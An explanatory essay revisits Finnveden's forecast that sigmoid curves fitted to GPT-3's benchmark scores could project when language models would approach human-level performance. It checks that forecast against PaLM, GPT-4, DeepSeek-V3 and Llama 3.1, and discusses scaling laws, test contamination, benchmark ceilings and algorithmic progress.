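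People still disagree about what went wrong with the original report. Alexander mostly blames the forecast of algorithmic progress, which assumed gains of only about 30% a year. He considers much of the rest sound, and cites a recalculation of a later version of the model that gives 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating the compute required for human-level AI, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That criticism matters more for Finnveden's comparison, because his numbers seemed to support her estimate of model size. Even Alexander rules out her shortest horizon, measured in seconds, since models can now do most tasks that take people seconds and still fall short of human-level AI.

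### An objection from the comments

The longest criticism of Finnveden's post came from a commenter who worked as a natural language processing researcher. They took benchmark trends "with a big grain of salt" as an indicator of automation.

The commenter first questioned what a human-level score means. The people who label a dataset often see short items without context, interpret the ambiguous ones differently and disagree about the answers. A model that gives any plausible answer to those items can match the human score, and after that the dataset can't separate a good model from a better one. The commenter argued that human-level performance on SuperGLUE partly shows that the humans were unreliable. Google's T5 model had already come close to that level after fine-tuning, without any great economic effect. ANLI is harder, but its questions were written to fool earlier models, and new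 ones written to fool GPT-3 might have erased GPT-3's small improvement.

The other concern was that a job involves more than producing the right text. Workers follow rules, give reasons for their decisions and answer for their mistakes. A customer service agent must also find information in complicated, badly designed computer systems, take actions in them and know what company policy allows. Someone must build a software interface that covers all these actions and rules before the job can be automated. The commenter pointed out that once this interface exists, a web page might serve the customer as well as a chatbot.

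Finnveden replied that many tasks don't need such high reliability. If a model made errors between 0.1% and 1% of the time, someone who used it to order something cheap every day might get the wrong item about once a year, and people already use translation and spell-checking tools that fail more often. He also guessed that 90% on most of these benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary interactions, because researchers had selected the questions for difficulty. The commenter disagreed, arguing that benchmarks become popular because they are easy to use and likely to show progress, and that many have turned out to be easy to game. Finnveden thought engineers could connect a model to a company's software in less than a year once the model could handle the ambiguities of language.

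Finnveden agreed that GPT-3 scaled up a millionfold couldn't do jobs such as journalism, management or programming as competently as a person. He accepted that specifying a task is a separate problem, and didn't think any job would disappear because someone described it to an extremely powerful model and added ten examples. He also didn't think automating the work of assistants would be transformative. But he maintained that benchmarks provide some information. If he learned that models would master dozens of them in 2022 rather than 2032, he would change his view of how fast the field was moving.

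### The automation forecast in 2026

By 2026, models could do much harder tasks than those in these benchmarks, yet customer service remained largely human work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) reports that worldwide call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the workforce data firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. This looks like the start of a real decline, though the timing alone doesn't show how much of it AI caused. In the Philippines, the wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, and The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes it as still expanding.

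Running costs, which had worried Finnveden, don't explain the delay. *Where will call center workers go?*, a LessWrong post, puts the cost of a call at $2-10 with a human agent and pennies with an AI one. The post says that the technology isn't good enough yet, that customers strongly prefer people, and that several prominent companies dismissed their call centre staff but soon rehired them. AI may even support some of these jobs. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that easier translation makes it easier to trade labour across countries. Finnveden said that rollout could take years, but he also thought the underlying capability would come quite easily, and the commenter's doubts about that have held up better.

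The forecast for personal assistants looks stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises a calendar and drafts emails summarising online research. These tasks are close to those listed in Cotra's report. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. A person who delegated errands to it would still have to check the results.

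Models can also do some of the work of a research assistant. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can analyse scientific data, generate plots and search for information online. But in March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that AI systems still appeared to be worse than human researchers at research judgment and creativity. This weakness doesn't count against Finnveden's forecast, which covered chores such as copy-editing and finding citations.

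AI can now do coding work well beyond the routine tasks he named. Cotra discusses tests by METR, an evaluation organisation where she now works, that included 19 software tasks METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four in every attempt. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) makes the same point about much larger projects whose results are easy to check. But Cotra put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at only 10%, partly because of AI's weakness in judgment and creativity.

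None of this directly tests what a larger GPT-3 could have done, because developers now train models differently. After a model learns to predict text, they train it with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They also train models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a substantially better pre-trained model than its predecessors, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI saw better returns from reinforcement learning. In 2020, when a reader asked how a model trained on human text could surpass the people who wrote it, Finnveden suggested fine-tuning a GPT-like model on a task with something like reinforcement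 learning.

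## How later models compared with the projections

Finnveden checked his curves against newer models in April 2022 and again in May 2023. The average score was close to the trend both times. He found this slightly disappointing because training methods had improved after GPT-3, so newer models should have performed better with the same compute.

### PaLM

The first check used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives its training compute as 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's. Google hadn't reported PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and training data using the Kaplan scaling laws. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he added PaLM's scores to his old graph without refitting the sigmoids, which were based only on OpenAI's eight models.

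SuperGLUE was above its projected curve, while common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were right on theirs. Cloze and completion, Winograd, and question answering were below theirs. ANLI, where GPT-3 had scored barely above chance, improved a lot, but Finnveden didn't find this surprising for a score that roughly follows a sigmoid. The average was almost exactly on trend, though he attached little importance to this because the categories were weighted arbitrarily.

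The GPT-3 paper was two years old by then, and Google's researchers had reported some improvements. Once Finnveden allowed for this, PaLM's result looked more like it had fallen below the projection. But PaLM's position on the graph was a guess. GPT-3's measured loss was slightly worse than the scaling laws predicted for its compute, which put its point a little too far to the left. If PaLM's loss was also worse than predicted, Finnveden compared it with too high a point on the curve, and it did better than it seemed.

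Commenters pointed out that Google had trained PaLM with roughly the mix of model size and data that the Kaplan laws recommend, so its continuing the trend was not very surprising. They were more curious about Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained with a different mix.

### The switch to Chinchilla scaling laws

In its 2022 work on Chinchilla, DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Under the Kaplan laws, as Finnveden had used them, data should grow as the 0.74 power of model size. DeepMind concluded that data and model size should grow in proportion, with about 21 tokens per parameter for a trillion-parameter model.

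One commenter overlaid graphs from the Chinchilla paper and estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve the performance that had previously required 10²⁷. Finnveden thought this estimate of a hundredfold reduction was too simple, because his projection already assumed that data would have to grow faster than in the graph the commenter used. The losses in the two scaling laws also weren't comparable, because they were measured on different text with different tokenization.

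By 2023 he had found a way to convert his data. DeepMind's formula for the part of the loss that training can remove is

reducible loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is parameters and D is tokens. The full formula adds a constant of 1.69, the floor that loss approaches. Finnveden replaced the total loss on his horizontal axis with this reducible loss, which also dealt with his earlier worry that a straight-line trend in total loss would eventually have to bend.

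For PaLM he simply put the parameter and token counts into the formula. That would probably have flattered OpenAI's smaller models, which had seen far more text than the Kaplan laws recommend but probably lacked the right training settings to benefit from it. For those eight models he took three steps:

1. Read the measured loss from the GPT-3 paper.
2. Use the Kaplan laws to find the smallest parameter and token counts that would give that loss.
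3. Put those counts into DeepMind's formula.

This assumes that the Kaplan scaling laws accurately describe OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI and DeepMind were about equally good at training a model with a given mix of size and data. Finnveden checked the results against those from the direct method. The implied compute differed by a factor of about 4 for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3, and hardly differed for the models in between. These errors are small compared with the effect of changing scaling laws.

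With the new axis, the point at which the average curve reaches 90% fell from about 10²⁸ FLOP to 5 × 10²⁶, or from some 32,000 times GPT-3's training compute to 1,600 times. The scores from GPT-3 and PaLM were the same as before, but better text prediction takes less compute under the new scaling laws. Under the old laws, 10²⁸ FLOP would train a model with about 68 trillion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. At 21 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with about 2 trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens. The smaller model would also take far less compute to run, though it needs more training text.

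By contrast, the median compute requirement in Cotra's brain-based estimate rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude when Finnveden put the new ratio of tokens to parameters into his copy of her model.

### PaLM-2 and GPT-4

By May 2023 there were two more models to compare, though their developers had published less about them. Google didn't disclose the size of PaLM-2, so Finnveden relied on a leak reported by CNBC, which gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. He estimated that PaLM-2 was as good as an efficiently trained model that used between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google had also switched to one-shot testing, with a single solved example in the prompt, so he redrew the graph with the one-shot scores of GPT-3 and PaLM, which are generally lower.

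PaLM-2's average was slightly above the trend on the lower compute estimate and slightly below it on the higher one. PaLM-2 was above or below the curves in much the same categories as PaLM. Finnveden suggested that this might be because the two models were similar and OpenAI's eight models still dominated the fit. The compute estimates were so far apart that the comparison could have revealed only a large error in the curves.

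For GPT-4's training compute, he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 64 times GPT-3's. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no size, data or compute figures, and it covers only four of the more than twenty benchmarks he had used. GPT-4 did better than projected on the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It did worse than projected on Winogrande and DROP, which combines reading comprehension with arithmetic, and scored as expected on HellaSwag. The average was again on trend.

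Finnveden would have expected slightly better performance, given better algorithms and GPT-4's fine-tuning. But OpenAI ran these four benchmarks on the base model, so fine-tuning could not have raised the scores. OpenAI had also changed the test format. It gave GPT-4 all the answers to a multiple-choice question and had it choose a letter, whereas the GPT-3 paper compared the probabilities of the answers themselves. This may partly explain GPT-4's high ARC score.

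A reader concluded from the GPT-4 graph that 95% was less than two orders of magnitude of compute away. Finnveden preferred the graph with only GPT-3 and PaLM, which covered more benchmarks. On his reading of that graph, 90% was about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three.

### Testing the method on other benchmarks

Four nearly solved tests provide little evidence about whether the method works. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested a very similar method on 36 model sizes from 11 recent architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The researchers held out the most capable models' scores, fitted a sigmoid to the rest and used it to predict the held-out scores.

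For overall scores one order of magnitude ahead, the mean error was 6 percentage points, and it grew with distance. Single tasks were much harder to predict. More than half had errors under 10%, but some predictions were far off, especially for multiple-choice tasks. The method also failed to predict far ahead when all the models it was fitted to scored poorly, which was the same problem Finnveden had with arithmetic. Forecasts of the average score one order of magnitude ahead therefore have decent support, but Finnveden's projection reached 90% more than two orders of magnitude beyond PaLM.

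Epoch AI also forecast that language models would reach human-level performance on BIG-Bench, a score of 80%, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with about a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10²⁶. In 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.5% on BIG-Bench Hard, the difficult subset used in Epoch AI's overall curve, with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighteenth of the forecast amount. Leaked questions may account for some of the difference.

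OpenAI was better placed to forecast GPT-4's performance because it could train small models the same way as the large one. It accurately predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Using models with up to a thousandth of the compute, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems on the HumanEval test. These forecasts were good for five of six difficulty groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and small models solve such problems too rarely to show a trend.

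### Newer base models

Some reports on base models, which have only learned to predict text, still include the benchmarks from 2020. Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) alongside Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares that model with DeepSeek-V3 under identical test conditions. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

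The table covers the four tests for which Finnveden had GPT-4 scores. The GPT-3 figures come from Brown and colleagues, the GPT-4 figures from OpenAI and the other two rows from DeepSeek. Each cell shows the raw percentage score, with the normalised score in brackets. The maximum is 99% for Winogrande, following Finnveden's rule, and 100% for the others.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Winogrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | DROP | Mean, normalised |
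|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 77.7 (0.57) | 79.3 (0.72) | 51.5 (0.35) | 36.5 (0.37) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 84.9 (0.71) | 88.9 (0.85) | 95.3 (0.94) | 89.0 (0.89) | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 87.5 (0.77) | 95.3 (0.94) | 96.3 (0.95) | 80.9 (0.81) | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 85.2 (0.72) | 89.2 (0.86) | 95.3 (0.94) | 86.0 (0.86) | 0.84 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.94 on ARC with about ten times GPT-3's compute, whereas Finnveden had thought in 2020 that near-optimal scores across the benchmarks would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute. But no model in the table averages 0.9, even on these four tests, and none used as much as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the results don't settle whether the revised curve was right about that point.

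These results suggest that compute alone had become a poor guide to benchmark scores. Finnveden judged GPT-4 to be on trend, so Llama 3.1 405B was below the trend, since it used about twice as much compute as GPT-4 and had a lower mean score. DeepSeek-V3 was above the trend because it nearly matched GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute.

The smaller models scored closer to the large ones than one might expect. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists OLMo 2 32B, an openly released model trained on 6 trillion tokens with about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at 83.9% on Winogrande and 87.3% on HellaSwag. Both scores are within two points of those listed for Llama 3.1 405B. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), where the models were tested with the same software, Llama 65B scored 86.1% on HellaSwag and Llama 3 70B scored 88.0%, although Llama 3 70B had more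 than eleven times the training compute.

### Prompts, leaked questions and ceilings

Part of this flattening comes from the tests, because the same benchmark can give very different results depending on how the questions are put. On the ARC Challenge, Llama 3 8B scores 58.2% in *Scaling with Collapse*, while Meta reports 79.7% for the slightly later 3.1 version. Such a large gap between similar models probably reflects whether the model is shown all the options at once. Smaller changes seem to matter less. Meta varied the answer labels, the order of the options and the wording of the instructions on MMLU and found its models robust to all of them, particularly the largest. But Llama 3.1 405B scored 82.2% on Winogrande in Meta's tests, three points lower than in DeepSeek's.

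Test questions also leak into training data. Meta looked for sequences of eight tokens that appeared in both a question and the training text, then compared a model's score on the whole test with its score on the questions that had little overlap. This method flagged 85% of HellaSwag and suggested that the overlap had added 14.3 points to the largest model's score. Taken at face value, that would lower the score from 89.2% to about 75%, below GPT-3's. On BIG-Bench Hard the estimated gain was 41 points. Effects this large are hard to believe in full, since overlapping questions may simply be easier, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* warns that all such methods produce false alarms and misses. Still, because of this possible leakage, reaching 80% on BIG-Bench Hard early is only weak evidence that progress required few resources.

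Winogrande looks much cleaner, since Meta flagged only 6% of it and found no gain from the overlap. Scores have also moved least on this test. PaLM had already reached 85.1% in 2022, with a fifteenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. In Meta's tests, Llama 3 70B scored 83.5%, slightly more than the 405B model, which is almost six times its size, though the difference is within the margin of error. Meta's researchers thought common-sense benchmarks like this one were probably saturated, meaning that better models no longer score much higher.

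If so, Finnveden's guess at the maximum matters a lot. Llama 3.1 405B's 85.2% is 0.72 on his scale, which assumes a maximum of 99%. If ambiguous or mislabelled questions limited the achievable score to 90%, the same result would be 0.88. People score 94%, which suggests the ceiling isn't quite that low, but Finnveden had no direct evidence that a model could reach 99%. In 2022 he already expected harder benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-Bench to be more informative, because a nearly solved test can show little further improvement.

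### How far algorithms moved the curve

Better training methods should reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. Scott Alexander cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, which would mean about a 13-fold improvement between the Chinchilla paper in March 2022 and the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B would then be equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2022 methods, and the revised curve reaches 90% at that level. The model averages 0.84 on the four tests in the table. Either the curve was somewhat optimistic, these tests understate the improvement because of their ceilings, or a general estimate of algorithmic progress doesn't apply to them.

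The gains varied across developers. DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B five months later with about a twelfth of the compute. Part of the difference came from Meta's decision to avoid a mixture-of-experts design to keep training stable. Meta credited most of its improvement over earlier Llama models to better data and greater scale, with little change in architecture.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined how the relationship between compute and scores changed over time. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested more than 2,000 further models, on six benchmarks harder than most of those from 2020. Unlike Finnveden, they looked at models after fine-tuning and other further training. They fitted a curve that about 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute should score below, then checked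 whether the curve from one period still held for models released in the next.

The curves held on four of the six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On these four, the share of models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. The main exception was competition mathematics, where newer models kept exceeding the old limit. Each period lasted only about three months. At a threefold gain per year, algorithms would improve by only about a third in that time, which would be easy to miss. But Zhang and colleagues also tested models released up to March 2026, a year after their last period. Outside mathematics, the best of these still mostly stayed under the old curves.

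Algorithmic progress probably has not improved every skill at the same rate. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated top score on the hardest mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. The estimated top score on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Most of Finnveden's categories test knowledge and language understanding, so they probably resemble MMLU-Pro more than competition mathematics, though his arithmetic category may be an exception.

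The study also tested a curve similar to Finnveden's. A sigmoid in the logarithm of compute described the top scores about as well as a more flexible curve, and fit later models slightly better. However, Zhang and colleagues estimated the sigmoid's floor and ceiling from the data, while Finnveden fixed them at 0 and 1. They also tested the curve only within the range of compute they had already observed. They found that base models' scores rose much less consistently with compute, and models with more compute often scored lower than others with less. Comparing two or three base models, as in the table, is therefore a noisy way to judge a trend.

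Training runs reached about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4. xAI says much of that compute went into reinforcement learning. Finnveden assumed that all of the compute goes into predicting text, so a base model at that scale would have needed a larger compute budget.
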